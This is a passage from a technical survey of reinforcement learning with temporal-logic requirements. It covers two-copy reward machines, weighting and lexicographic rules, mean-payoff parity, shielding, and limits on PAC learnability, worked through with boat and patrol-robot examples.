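The probability of moving across has to be $1-\lambda$, because a discount factor of $\lambda$ has the same effect as a $1-\lambda$ chance at each step that the rewards stop. The agent is then still in copy 0 for its $i$-th step with probability $\lambda^{i-1}$, which is the weight that discounting gives to that step's reward. In both the preprint by Hahn and colleagues and the version published at the ECAI conference, a figure caption correctly gives the probability of moving across as $1-\lambda$, but the formal definition gives it as $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the definition as printed would amount to a discount factor of 0.01, and a reward of 1 now would be worth more than a reward of 99 one step later.

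Let $W(q,0)$ be the best expected total from state $q$ of copy 0, and $J^*(q)$ the best probability of success. The main theorem states that for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and every large enough $f$, all values of $\zeta$ close enough to 1 give

$$V^*(q) + f J^*(q) \;\le\; W(q,0) \;\le\; V^*(q) + f J^*(q) + \varepsilon.$$

For the boat, the total is $100 + f$. The agent earns this by circling in copy 0 for 100 steps on average, then finishing in copy 1. This policy is optimal in the two-copy task, although the original task has no optimal policy.

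To use the learned policy in the original task, the agent follows the copy-0 part for a fixed number of steps and then the copy-1 part. Tossing the same coin again would discount the points twice, once through the coin and once through the task's own discount factor. The circling boat would earn

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} 0.99^{2i} \approx 50.3$$

points instead of nearly 100.

Hahn and colleagues state that Q-learning finds the optimal policy in the two copies. Copy 1 has no discounting, however, so the false estimates for waiting that can trap undiscounted Q-learning can occur there too. Their experiments used an additional discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999$, but this can require a lower $\zeta$, while the theorem requires one close to 1. In the patrol example, with the distances assumed above and $\zeta = 0.99$, the robot needs 100 rounds on average to earn $f$, and by then the extra discount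 has removed most of it. Safe patrolling in copy 1 is worth $0.169f$ and the gamble $0.188f$, so the robot would repair the wire after all. With $\zeta = 0.5$ the values are $0.910f$ and $0.751f$, so the robot would correctly choose safe patrolling.

### How large the payment has to be

The finishing bonus from earlier had to be large enough to make the boat leave the lagoon. The reward $f$ doesn't have to outweigh the points collected there, because in the two copies the coin ends the collection of points, and after that the agent can earn only $f$. If the lagoon is free of risk, any positive $f$ makes the agent learn to finish.

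$f$ must be large enough to stop the agent from accepting a lower probability of success in exchange for more reward. In the patrol, the gamble gains about 0.5 in reward and loses 0.2 in probability of success, so $f$ must exceed about 2.5. The proof gives a sufficient value, which is roughly the largest possible difference in discounted reward divided by the smallest loss in probability of success that a wrong policy can cause. That loss depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer does not know.

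Setting $f$ too low can do more harm than is apparent in training. Suppose each step of circling also sinks the boat with probability $h$. One more step earns 1 point and risks losing $f$ with probability $h$, so the agent keeps circling in copy 0 whenever $hf < 1$. With $h = 0.001$ and $f = 10$ it circles, and in training it reaches copy 1 afloat 91% of the time. If the designer then lets it circle for 459 steps, as the transfer to the original task suggests, it is still afloat only 63% of the time. The policy that the specification requires leaves at once and finishes with probability 1. The agent learns this policy only if $f$ is above 1,000, or above 1,000,000 if $h$ is one in a million.

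So the designer, or whoever tunes the algorithm, has to choose $f$, and no single choice is right for every environment, as one would expect from the impossibility theorem of Alur and colleagues. The advantage over an ordinary bonus is that $f$ is not part of the specification. If it turns out to be too small, the designer can raise it and train again without changing the task.

Setting $f$ extremely high has drawbacks. If $f$ is 1,000, an error of 0.001 in the learned probability of success changes the estimated value by a whole point, enough to hide real differences in reward. $\zeta$ must also move closer to 1 as $f$ grows, because any bonus for accepting transitions on failed runs grows with $f$. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar problem with several requirements in order of priority. A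 learner cannot reliably compare estimated probabilities one requirement at a time, because the slightest error in the first outweighs every real difference in the others. The paper also uses weighted bonuses, and relies on there being a smallest gap between the probabilities that positional policies can achieve.

### Nine small case studies

Hahn and colleagues tested the two-copy method with tabular Q-learning on nine problems, all with $\lambda = 0.99$. In the table, $f = 10$ and $\zeta = 0.99$ are the default values.

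| Case | What the rewards add | Product states | Episodes | Time (s) | $f$ | $\zeta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | lowest cost instead of shortest path | 6 | 3,000 | 0.56 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Promises | advances for taking on an obligation | 16 | 3,000 | 0.71 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Robot, 4-by-4 grid | a lower-priority goal | 64 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Virus | a lower-priority goal | 859 | 150,000 | 61.28 | 10 | 0.95 |
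| Busy ring | time spent negotiating access | 169 | 175,000 | 45.38 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Two accepting regions | preference for one region | 6 | 30,000 | 4.80 | 500 | 0.99 |
| Office patrol with wire | completed rounds | 876 | 350,000 | 165.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Office deliveries | mail before coffee | 1,248 | 200,000 | 77.27 | 100 | 0 |
| Office deliveries with wire | mail before coffee | 1,254 | 250,000 | 111.01 | 100 | 0 |

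In every case, the values of the learned policy matched those from the linear programs. This is good evidence that the construction is correct and that Q-learning can solve it when the settings suit the problem. The settings vary a great deal between problems, and size doesn't explain the variation, since one of the two smallest problems has the largest $f$. The two delivery problems use $\zeta = 0$, which lies outside the range in the theorem and ends the run at the first accepting transition in copy 1. This is harmless if accepting transitions occur only after the delivery, but it would be wrong for a requirement that a run can seem to satisfy for a while and then violate.

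The office problems were hard to explore, so Hahn and colleagues started their Q-tables with high values, which makes untried actions look attractive. They don't compare their method with others, and they report only one group of settings per problem, so the table doesn't show how many settings failed. Checking the result required the full model, and anyone who has the full model can solve the task with the linear programs alone. In an unknown environment, where the two copies are needed, this check on whether $f$ was large enough isn't available. Results from tables of up to 1,254 states also provide little evidence about neural networks, whose errors in estimating success could easily exceed the differences that $f$ has to magnify.

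### Preferences, repairs and promises

Hahn and colleagues suggest several uses besides the boat race, including expressing a preference among accepting states. For example, a boat might have to visit some harbour infinitely often, with a reward for each step it spends in its home harbour. However, the reward influences only the early part of the run. Home and foreign harbours are equally good in copy 1, so the boat could use the home harbour for 459 steps and a foreign one forever after, and lose less than 1 point. If the reward policy satisfies the requirement by itself, the designer can avoid this by never switching.

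Another use is the *repair machine*, which lets the agent rewrite some observations, at a cost, before the automaton receives them. The agent should satisfy the requirement with as little rewriting as possible. Suppose a boat has to record a buoy infinitely often, but its sensor is broken and each invented sighting costs 2. Inventing one at every step has a total discounted cost of 200. Waiting 459 steps before starting reduces this to below 2, and longer waits bring it arbitrarily close to 0. A discounted cost therefore does little to discourage repairs that the agent can postpone.

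The last suggestion is the *Ulysses contract*, a commitment that stops an agent from giving in to temptation later. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could listen to the sirens safely. Here the requirement is the contract and the rewards are the temptations. The analogy works well for a contract such as "never leave the mast", which is a safety property. But a contract to sail home eventually would let Ulysses stay with the sirens for as long as he liked, provided he could still get home afterwards.

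In *Omega-Regular Decision Processes*, Hahn and colleagues let the agent make such commitments during the run. An action may require a promise about all future behaviour, such as "decontaminate before entering the clean laboratory again". The agent may take that action and receive its reward only if it keeps the promise with probability 1. A new automaton checks all the promises made so far, and learning then proceeds as for an omega-regular reward machine. The laboratory example took 20 minutes.

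The new automaton can be exponentially larger than the one for a single promise. In a test with 10,000 random LTL formulas, the construction finished within ten minutes for 99.47%. The automata averaged about 48,000 states before simplification and about 7 after.

### When probabilities differ by a hair

Under strict priority, a tiny change in risk can sharply change the value of a task. If circling in the lagoon carries no risk, the boat can earn almost 100 points before it finishes. If each step of circling has a one-in-a-billion chance of sinking the boat, every step lowers its best chance of success, so it has to leave at once and earns nothing. A designer could not determine by testing whether the risk is zero or one in a billion.

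A learning agent with an ordinary $f$ would not detect the difference and would circle in both. Most designers would probably prefer that to what they had specified. Any finite $f$ sets an exchange rate between success and reward. If $f$ is 10,000, one percentage point of success is worth 100 points of reward. Suppose policy A succeeds with probability 0.9999 and earns nothing, while policy B succeeds with probability 0.9998 and earns 100. Under strict priority, A is better, but the agent learns B unless $f$ is above 1,000,000. Telling the two probabilities apart by counting failures would take roughly 120,000 runs of each policy.

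The order in which requirements are ranked can greatly affect how likely each is to be met. In one of Hahn and colleagues' grid examples, a robot moves two cells with probability $p$ and one cell otherwise. It should visit either of two pairs of cells infinitely often and never enter a dangerous cell. If the visits take priority, the robot achieves them with probability 1 and avoids danger with probability $1 - p(1-p)$. If safety takes priority, it avoids danger with probability 1 but achieves the visits only with probability $p$. For $p = 0.5$, the first order gives a 25% risk of danger and the second a 50% risk of failing to achieve the visits. Neither order lets a designer specify that a 5% risk of danger is acceptable in exchange for a better chance at the visits.

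## Other ways to combine a requirement with a reward

Weighted sums, which seem a natural way to accept some risk in exchange for better results, tend to produce extremes, as the boat's finishing bonus did. The designer multiplies each goal by a number, and the agent maximises the total. Suppose a patrol robot at a depot can *deliver*, which earns 1 and leaves it at the depot, or *go* to the charger, which earns 0. At the charger it can *stay* or *return* to the depot, and both earn 0. The robot has to recharge infinitely often, $\mathsf{GF}\,\textit{charger}$, and should make as many deliveries as it can.

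Let the designer add a bonus $w$ for each arrival at the charger. A robot that makes $k$ deliveries between charges needs $k+2$ steps per round, so its average reward is

$$\frac{k+w}{k+2}.$$

If $w$ is below 2, this grows with $k$, and the best plan is never to recharge. If $w$ is above 2, it shrinks with $k$, and the best plan is to shuttle between depot and charger without delivering anything. If $w$ is exactly 2, every plan of this kind earns the same, and so does never recharging. No bonus therefore makes delivering a lot and recharging occasionally the only best plan. With discounting, the threshold is $1+\gamma$ instead of 2, but the best plans on either side of it are the same.

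### Only weighted sums reduce to one reward

Skalse and Abate prove a general theorem about combining goals. Take several discounted rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_k$, and let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of $R_i$ under policy $\pi$. A combined objective is any rule that ranks all policies on the basis of these totals. If some single Markov reward produces the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum

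$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,R_i(s,a).$$

The theorem resembles a result that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

A single Markov reward therefore cannot express most other rules for combining goals. It cannot reproduce a lexicographic rule, which maximises $J_1$ and uses $J_2$ only to break ties, when the two rewards are neither trivial, equivalent nor opposite. Suppose policies A and B have the same $J_1$, below the maximum, and B has the higher $J_2$. Under the lexicographic rule, a small change to A that raises $J_1$ puts the changed policy above B. Under a single discounted reward, the value of the changed policy approaches the value of A as the change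 shrinks, so A must be worth at least as much as B. This contradicts the lexicographic rule, which ranks B above A.

Rules that use thresholds have a similar problem. One rule ranks policies by how many of the rewards reach a given level. This count jumps from one whole number to the next, while a discounted total changes gradually as the policy does, so no single reward reproduces the ranking if some policy reaches a level and another misses it. Another rule maximises $J_2$ among policies for which $J_1$ is at least $c$. Skalse and Abate show that no single reward can express this rule either, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

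The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. A designer who only needs the right policy to come out on top can still use a large weight for a lexicographic rule, much like the payment $f$ for omega-regular reward machines. Among the deterministic positional policies of a finite environment, let $\delta$ be the gap in $J_1$ between the best value and the next best, and let $D$ be the largest difference in $J_2$. Any weight

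$$w > \frac{D}{\delta}$$

on $R_1$ then gives the lexicographic optimum. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $D = 100$, a weight above 10,000 is enough, but $\delta$ again depends on the transition probabilities.

When the requirement is a threshold, giving it a large weight may not help. Suppose the robot must deliver as much as possible while reaching a certain discounted number of charges, which is more than zero but fewer than constant shuttling would give. At the depot, the best policy sometimes delivers and sometimes leaves for the charger. Any reward that makes this policy optimal makes both actions optimal there, so delivering forever is also optimal, even though it misses the threshold.

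### Average reward under a parity condition

Another option is to keep "recharge infinitely often" as a requirement, since it is not a discounted reward, and maximise average reward among the runs that satisfy it. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Marcin Jurdziński studied this in 2005 for games, in which an opponent makes some of the moves. They stated the requirement as a parity condition. Each state has a number, and in the version used here the lowest number that recurs forever must be even. For the robot, the charger gets 0 and the depot gets 1. A *mean-payoff parity* objective requires a run to satisfy the parity condition and have an average reward of at least a threshold $\nu$.

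*Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) solves the problem for MDPs in polynomial time if the transition probabilities are known. Its algorithm looks for end components in which the lowest number is even and the agent can average at least $\nu$ without leaving. Inside such a component the agent can meet both conditions with probability 1, so the remaining problem is to reach one, as it is for a requirement alone.

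The depot and the charger together form such a component for $\nu = 1$, because delivering forever averages 1. But a robot that delivers forever never recharges. To average 1 and still keep recharging, it has to make longer and longer stretches of deliveries between charges, as in the two-state example of Kazemi and colleagues. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2010) proves that an optimal policy can always consist of two memoryless policies and an unbounded counter. For the robot, one policy delivers and the other heads for the charger. A bounded counter can come as close to the optimum as the designer likes. For example, 198 deliveries per charge give an average of 0.99.

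Either some memoryless policy is optimal, or every optimal policy needs infinite memory, and Chatterjee and colleagues give a linear program that determines which case holds. The same dichotomy holds for games. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) proves this using the idea that a player can repeat a higher-reward cycle for longer and longer before taking the detour needed to meet the requirement. The player pursuing the objective may need infinite memory, but *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) shows that the opponent never needs any.

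A strict threshold makes the problem much easier. If the robot's average has to be above 0.95, it can make 39 deliveries per charge, for an average of 39/41. It can also do without the counter by leaving for the charger with probability 1/40 at each step, which gives

$$\frac{1 - 1/40}{1 + 1/40} \approx 0.951.$$

Dantam and Mayr (2026) prove in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* that randomisation can replace memory in this way in every finite MDP with a strict threshold. Without randomisation, the agent may need exponentially many memory states. Against an opponent, a randomising player still needs memory, in the worst case one memory state for each even number in the parity condition.

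The designer would not want a robot that charges less and less often, because in practice its battery would run flat. Neither the average nor the requirement reflects this. Chatterjee and Doyen also study an *energy* condition, under which an initial credit plus all gains and losses so far must never fall below zero. In one of their examples, the agent has to reach a marked state infinitely often. It first collects energy by looping 20 times, then makes an attempt that uses 20 units and succeeds with probability 1/2. After a failure, it collects another 10 units and tries again.

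If each of the robot's deliveries uses 1 unit of energy and each visit to the charger supplies 40, an energy condition limits the robot to 40 deliveries per visit in the long run. The robot can store energy from several visits before making deliveries, since the model gives the battery no maximum capacity. The energy condition is stricter than requiring an average of at least zero. When gains and losses are random, the average can meet that requirement with probability 1 even if every initial credit leaves some chance of running out. The energy condition is also harder to handle, since deciding whether an agent can satisfy it together with a parity condition with probability 1 is at least as hard as solving parity games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm was known in 2011. The memory the agent needs is at most twice the number of states times the largest gain or loss.

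All these algorithms need a model of the environment. Kazemi and colleagues learn without one, using the extra bit that occasionally calls the agent back to the requirement, and the robot's task meets their assumptions. If the bit switches with probability $\beta$ at each step, the robot makes $1/\beta$ deliveries on average before each trip, so it averages about

$$\frac{1}{1+2\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the default in the experiments, this is 0.91. Kazemi and colleagues report an average of 0.999 on a two-state problem of this form, which cannot be reached with $\beta = 0.05$, so they presumably lowered $\beta$ after training. None of their seven problems took more than two seconds to learn. The designer still has to choose how fast $\beta$ falls, and for a real robot the final value matters because it determines how long the battery has to last.

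### Several requirements at once

Sometimes the designer can restate the reward as a further requirement. The robot then has to recharge infinitely often and deliver infinitely often, and perhaps also avoid a dangerous area. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, extend the $\zeta$ scheme to any number of omega-regular requirements, which the designer can either rank or weight. With weights, the agent maximises

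$$\sum_{i} w_i \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\varphi_i),$$

where $\Pr_\pi(\varphi_i)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ satisfies requirement $\varphi_i$.

Rewarding each requirement separately can make it better for an agent to ignore one of them. Suppose that an accepting transition for charging may end the run with a reward of 10, and one for delivering may end it with a reward of 1. A robot that alternates between the two earns about 5.5 on average, because only one of them can end the run, while a robot that only charges earns 10. Hahn and colleagues therefore add one bit per requirement to record whether an accepting transition for it has occurred. The agent can choose when to "cash in", which clears the bits and, with probability $1-\zeta$, ends the run with a reward equal to the total weight of the requirements whose bits were set. The alternating robot can then wait until both bits are set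 and earn 11.

To enforce a ranking, the weights have to be far enough apart. If $p_{\min}$ is the smallest difference between the probabilities with which two positional policies satisfy the same requirement, it is enough that

$$w_i \ge \Big(1 + \frac{1}{p_{\min}}\Big)\,w_{i+1}.$$

For $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and three requirements, the weights can be 10,201, 101 and 1. Like $\delta$, $p_{\min}$ depends on the transition probabilities.

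If the designer doesn't want a strict ranking, varying the weights on the requirements shows which trade-offs are available. In one example, an agent chooses how many times to flip two coins, up to four. The first coin, which lands heads with probability 1/12, should never land heads, and the second, which lands heads with probability 1/4, should do so at least once. With equal weights, the agent learned to flip four times, which satisfies the two requirements with probabilities 0.71 and 0.68. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it flipped twice, which gives probabilities of 0.84 and 0.44. The agent could also set both coins to heads, and did so when the second requirement had nearly all the weight.

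Hahn and colleagues also tested a robot similar to the one at the depot. It must visit four numbered cells infinitely often (patrol), never enter a dangerous cell (safety) and visit a charging cell infinitely often (charging). It moves one or two cells at random, as in the earlier grid example. The table shows some of the results and lists the requirements and their probabilities in order of priority.

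| Problem | Requirements, highest priority first | Product states | Probabilities | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 grid | patrol, safety, charging | 1,024 | 1, 0, 1 | 6.37 |
| 4-by-4 grid | safety, patrol, charging | 1,024 | 1, 0, 1 | 1.95 |
| 5-by-5 grid | patrol, safety, charging | 1,600 | 1, 1, 1 | 12.49 |
| Computer virus | reach one computer, reach another without infecting two others | 58,248 | 1, 0 | 41.43 |
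| Computer virus | the same two, in reverse order | 58,248 | 1, 0.25 | 191.97 |
| Drone | avoid restricted zones, visit three waypoints | 732,672 | 1, 1 | 93.57 |

On the small grid, the robot cannot patrol forever without eventually entering a dangerous cell, so it gives up whichever of these two requirements has lower priority. On the larger grid, it can satisfy all three requirements. The number of states is a poor predictor of learning time. In another test, the agent had to cross each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, with all bridges weighted equally. The product had more than 5 million states, but the agent learned in 3.55 seconds to cross six bridges exactly once, the maximum possible. Hahn and colleagues tuned the settings by hand for each problem.

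But turning the deliveries into a requirement loses information. A robot that makes one delivery per charge and a robot that makes 198 both satisfy the two requirements with probability 1, although their average rewards are 0.33 and 0.99. Hahn and colleagues point out that one could add a discounted reward with the lowest priority, using the method of Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic. That method lets the agent choose only among actions that are best for the higher priorities.

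### The cheapest policy that satisfies the formula

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, keep a full numerical cost. Their agent looks for the cheapest policy among those most likely to satisfy an LTL formula. The cost of a policy is

$$C(\pi) + \lambda\,g(\pi),$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the expected cost before the run settles, $g(\pi)$ is the average cost per step afterwards, and $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. Both count only successful runs.

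One of their examples shows why using costs alone can be awkward. A sender wants a packet to arrive without interference. On one route, a hacker always reads the packet but passes it on. On the other, a hacker steals it with probability $p$, and otherwise it arrives untouched. Only the second route can succeed. If the designer attaches long-run average costs only to the final states "received" and "stolen", the second route has a lower average cost only if "received" has a higher cost than "stolen". Requiring that nobody interferes avoids this problem because it rules out the first route before costs are compared.

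The method needs more than ordinary experience. The agent must have a simulator in which it can try any action in any state, and must know a number $b > 0$ such that no possible transition has a probability below $b$. All costs must be positive. The algorithm then works in four steps:

1. It samples every action often enough to find all possible transitions, and computes the largest accepting end components.
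2. In each component, it finds a policy with the lowest average cost, then makes it slightly random so that it still visits accepting states infinitely often.
3. It finds a policy that reaches these components with the highest probability, and at the lowest cost among such policies.
4. It joins the policies together.

With high probability, the result is within $\varepsilon_\varphi$ of the best probability of success and within $\varepsilon_V$ of the best cost. A sufficient number of samples for each action in each state is, up to constants and logarithms,

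$$\frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon_V^2}\left(\frac{|S|^2\,\bar V^4}{c_{\min}^2\,\varepsilon_\varphi^4} + \lambda^2 \sum_i \frac{|A_i|^2 c_{\max}^2}{(1-\Delta_i)^2}\right).$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of product states, $\bar V$ is a bound on total cost, $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest cost of a step, and $|A_i|$ is the size of the $i$-th component. The longer the starting state affects a run in that component, the closer $\Delta_i$ is to 1. With everything else fixed, halving $\varepsilon_\varphi$ multiplies the first term in the brackets by 16.

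Voloshin and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small version of Pacman, in which the agent must eventually collect food and always avoid a ghost. The theory requires about 350 samples per state and action just to find the end components, but in practice 11 were enough for a good policy. The probability of success approached 1 much faster than with a Q-learning method for LTL tasks, even when that method received extra shaping rewards. On a discretised version of the car that must get up a hill, the algorithm also reached a probability near 1. Q-learning failed there without shaping rewards but did fairly well with them. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) continues this line of work with experience replay, in which a learner reuses stored experience.

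Suppose each delivery by the patrol robot has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 2. The lowest-cost behaviour is to deliver forever, so step 2 of the algorithm makes the robot choose an action at random with some small probability, such as 0.01. At the depot, half of these random choices send it to the charger, about once in 200 steps. But if the charger is three steps away, turning back is the lowest-cost action at each step along the corridor, so the robot needs three random choices in a row to get there. The chance of that is $0.005^3$, or one in 8 million, although the robot still recharges infinitely often with probability 1.

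Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest either adding time limits to the formula or lowering the cost of policies that reach accepting states quickly. The second remedy resembles ordinary reward shaping, but the algorithm considers only policies that satisfy the formula with the highest probability. A badly chosen cost can therefore make the robot slow or wasteful, but it cannot make the robot give up charging.

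### Blocking unsafe actions

Unlike these learning methods, *shielding* prevents the robot from entering a dangerous area during training. A shield is a program between the agent and the environment that blocks unsafe actions without changing the reward. Hahn and colleagues describe shielding as a combination of reinforcement learning and a kind of synthesis that constructs a controller along with a proof that the controller is correct.

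A simple shield needs a list of bad states and a list of possible transitions, but not exact probabilities. It removes the bad states, then prunes actions and states as in the graph search for omega-regular reward machines, until no remaining action can lead to a removed state. The agent can explore the remaining actions freely and maximise deliveries with any learning algorithm. As long as the list of transitions is right, it never enters a bad state.

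This works because a run that violates a safety property does so at a specific step, and the shield can block the action that would make the violation possible. A run that violates $\mathsf{GF}\,\textit{charger}$ has no such step, because the robot can still recharge after any number of deliveries. If the shield allows every finite number of deliveries, it also allows delivering forever. Blocking the 41st delivery in a row would rule out a robot that makes 41 deliveries per charge, even though that robot satisfies the requirement.

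The same argument applies to any shield that bases its decisions on the run so far. Every run it rules out contains a blocked action at some finite step, so the runs it allows form a safety property, and $\mathsf{GF}\,\textit{charger}$ is not a safety property. This is also why removing actions was not enough for omega-regular reward machines, and the agent had to switch policies to finish.

A shield can protect the possibility of recharging, for example by blocking a one-way door that leads away from the charger. It can also enforce a stronger requirement that sets a deadline for returning to the charger. If at most 40 steps may pass between visits, the robot makes 38 deliveries per round and averages 0.95 per step. For a robot with a battery, a deadline may be closer to what the designer meant than "infinitely often".

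But sometimes no deadline can be guaranteed. Suppose the door to the charger opens with probability 1/2 at each attempt. A robot that keeps trying gets in with probability 1, but it may need more attempts than any fixed deadline allows. A shield that requires certainty of meeting a deadline would reject every action, even at the start. A shield that allows a small risk at each step avoids this, but the risk accumulates. At 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one failure within 1,000 steps is 63%.

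## What can be learned from finite experience

Most of the learning methods described so far have a parameter whose safe value depends on unknown probabilities. An agent that works with the requirement directly, without rewards, also faces this problem, because after finitely many steps it knows the transition probabilities only approximately. For a requirement such as "always stay afloat", an arbitrarily small error in those probabilities can make it choose the worst possible policy.

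Alur and colleagues prove this with a small example, adapted here to a boat moored beside a reef. The boat can *stay* or *dash* through the reef to a harbour. In the real environment the mooring always holds and a dash always sinks the boat, so staying is safe forever. Suppose the agent's estimates are off by 0.001. In its model, a boat that stays has a 0.001 probability of sinking at each step because the mooring fails, and a dash has a 0.001 probability of succeeding. A boat that stays forever in this model is certain to sink eventually, so the best policy is to dash at once. In the real environment that policy is certain to fail. Any error above zero has the same effect. Under discounted reward, by contrast, a small enough error in the probabilities reduces the agent's reward only slightly.

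### Which formulas have a guarantee

A PAC guarantee is a promise about the policy $\hat\pi$ that an agent will have after $N$ samples:

$$\Pr\big(J(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi J(\pi) - \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The user picks the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and the failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm must be able to compute $N$ from these two numbers, the requirement, and the numbers of states and actions. It can't use the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them yet.

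In 2022, Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has such a guarantee if and only if it is *finitary*, which means that for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Cross the line within 100 steps" is finitary. $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{line}$ and $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{lagoon}$ are not, because however long the boat has circled, it may still leave or stay. Formulas that are not finitary lack the guarantee even if the agent can try any action in any state at any time, which a real boat could not do.

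### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses two environments, illustrated here with a boat in a bay. At each step, the boat can try the *east* or the *west* exit. In the first environment, trying east takes it to the line with probability $p$, and trying west takes it onto the rocks with probability $p$. Otherwise it stays in the bay. In the second environment, the exits are swapped. The boat has to reach the line eventually, and in each environment, repeating one of the actions achieves this with probability 1.

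Any policy's probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1. Both exits open with the same probability, so the boat leaves at the same random time in either environment. Each departure that leads to the line in one environment leads to the rocks in the other. Every policy therefore falls short of the optimum by at least one half in one or both environments. A policy that tosses a coin at every step succeeds half the time in each.

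Until the boat first leaves the bay, the agent's experience is the same in both environments. The chance that it has left at least once in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 tries reveal the better action about 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases the agent has to guess, so it picks the right action about 50.5% of the time overall.

When the agent has to guess, it is wrong at least half the time in one of the two environments. Its failure probability there is at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$, and a guarantee needs this to be at most $\delta$. Hence

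$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

| Exit probability $p$ | Chance of seeing an exit in 10,000 tries | Minimum $N$ for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 1,609 |
| 0.0001 | 0.63 | 16,094 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | about 1.6 million |

The environment has three states and two actions for every value of $p$, so an algorithm that computes $N$ from these two numbers gets the same $N$ in every row. Any such $N$ is too small when $p$ is small enough.

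Discounted reward avoids the problem because the choice of action barely changes the discounted value. If reaching the line gives a reward of 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p$ is one in a million, the better action has a value of about 0.0001. An agent that guesses wrong puts the boat on the rocks but loses almost no value, so the guarantee still holds.

The same pair of environments works for other formulas with different labels. Take "pass a buoy infinitely often", with one buoy in the bay, another beyond the good exit and none at the rocks. Every boat eventually leaves the bay, so it meets the requirement exactly when it takes the good exit. For the general case, Yang and colleagues show that every formula that is not finitary has what they call an *uncommittable* sequence. In one kind, repeating a finite piece $w_b$ forever satisfies the formula, but switching to another ending after any number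 of repetitions violates it:

$$w_a w_b^{\omega} \models \varphi, \qquad w_a w_b^{\,i}\, w_c w_d^{\omega} \not\models \varphi \quad \text{for all } i.$$

The verdicts are reversed in the other kind. To find such a sequence, they look in the formula's Rabin automaton for a path from an accepting cycle to a rejecting cycle, or the reverse. They put the labels of $w_b$ on the bay and the two possible endings behind the exits.

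To prove the positive half, Yang and colleagues turn a finitary formula into an automaton that accepts or rejects every run within $H$ steps, and give a reward of 1 for acceptance. An existing algorithm for rewards over a fixed number of steps then gives the learning guarantee. The number of samples is polynomial in $H$ and in the size of the product of the environment and the automaton, but the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. This size counts as a constant in the definition of learnability because the formula is fixed.

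### Experiments, and a concurrent proof

To see how existing methods behave, Yang and colleagues tested 15 algorithms. They combined five reward schemes, from Sadigh, Bozkurt, Hahn and their colleagues, with Q-learning and two variants of it. In the three-state environment, they used five values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. They estimated how often each algorithm learned a policy within 0.1 of the best.

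The success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, but it rose later when $p$ was smaller. The results were similar for all the algorithms and in a grid world with sticky cells and traps. Yang and colleagues describe the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate as growing exponentially as $p$ falls. But they divided $p$ by the same factor each time, so growth proportional to $1/p$, which the lower bound predicts, would also look exponential from one step to the next. The experiments show that these algorithms learn, but nobody can say how long they will take without knowing $p$.

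Alur and colleagues independently proved, at about the same time, that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for safety or for reachability. Their definition of the guarantee differs slightly in that it limits how often a learner that runs forever may hold a policy more than $\varepsilon$ below the best. Yang and colleagues point out that the theorem on safety requires only one safety requirement to be unlearnable. It therefore leaves open whether some other infinite-horizon formula has a guarantee. The theorem of Yang and colleagues rules this out because it supplies a pair of environments for each such formula.

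### Continuous objectives

In 2023, Yang and colleagues proved that every uniformly continuous objective, whether numerical or not, has a PAC guarantee. As before, uniform continuity means that runs with the same first $H$ steps have nearly the same value, for a large enough $H$.

Their proof considers only the first $H$ steps. It treats each possible history as a separate state, gives the agent a single reward at step $H$ based on the history so far, and applies the same existing algorithm as for finitary formulas. This proves that a finite number of samples is enough, but the method is impractical because even an environment with three states and two actions has about $10^{78}$ histories of 100 steps. The 2023 definition of learnability therefore no longer requires the number of samples to be polynomial.

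A second theorem assumes computability instead of continuity. An objective is computable if a program can read a run step by step and approximate the objective's value to any required accuracy. Every computable objective is uniformly continuous, and a program can compute the necessary $H$, so a learning algorithm can carry out the construction.

A yes-or-no requirement is continuous exactly when it is finitary. Its only values are 0 and 1, so if two runs that agree for $H$ steps have values within one half of each other, those values are equal.

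Yang and colleagues apply the theorem to discounted reward machines, to Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors, and to geometric LTL. In geometric LTL, each temporal operator expires with a fixed probability at every step. With one operator and an expiry probability of 0.1, runs that agree for 44 steps have values within 0.01 of each other. The proof relies on all operators expiring at the same step, so it requires agreement for 459 steps with two operators and about 4,600 with three.

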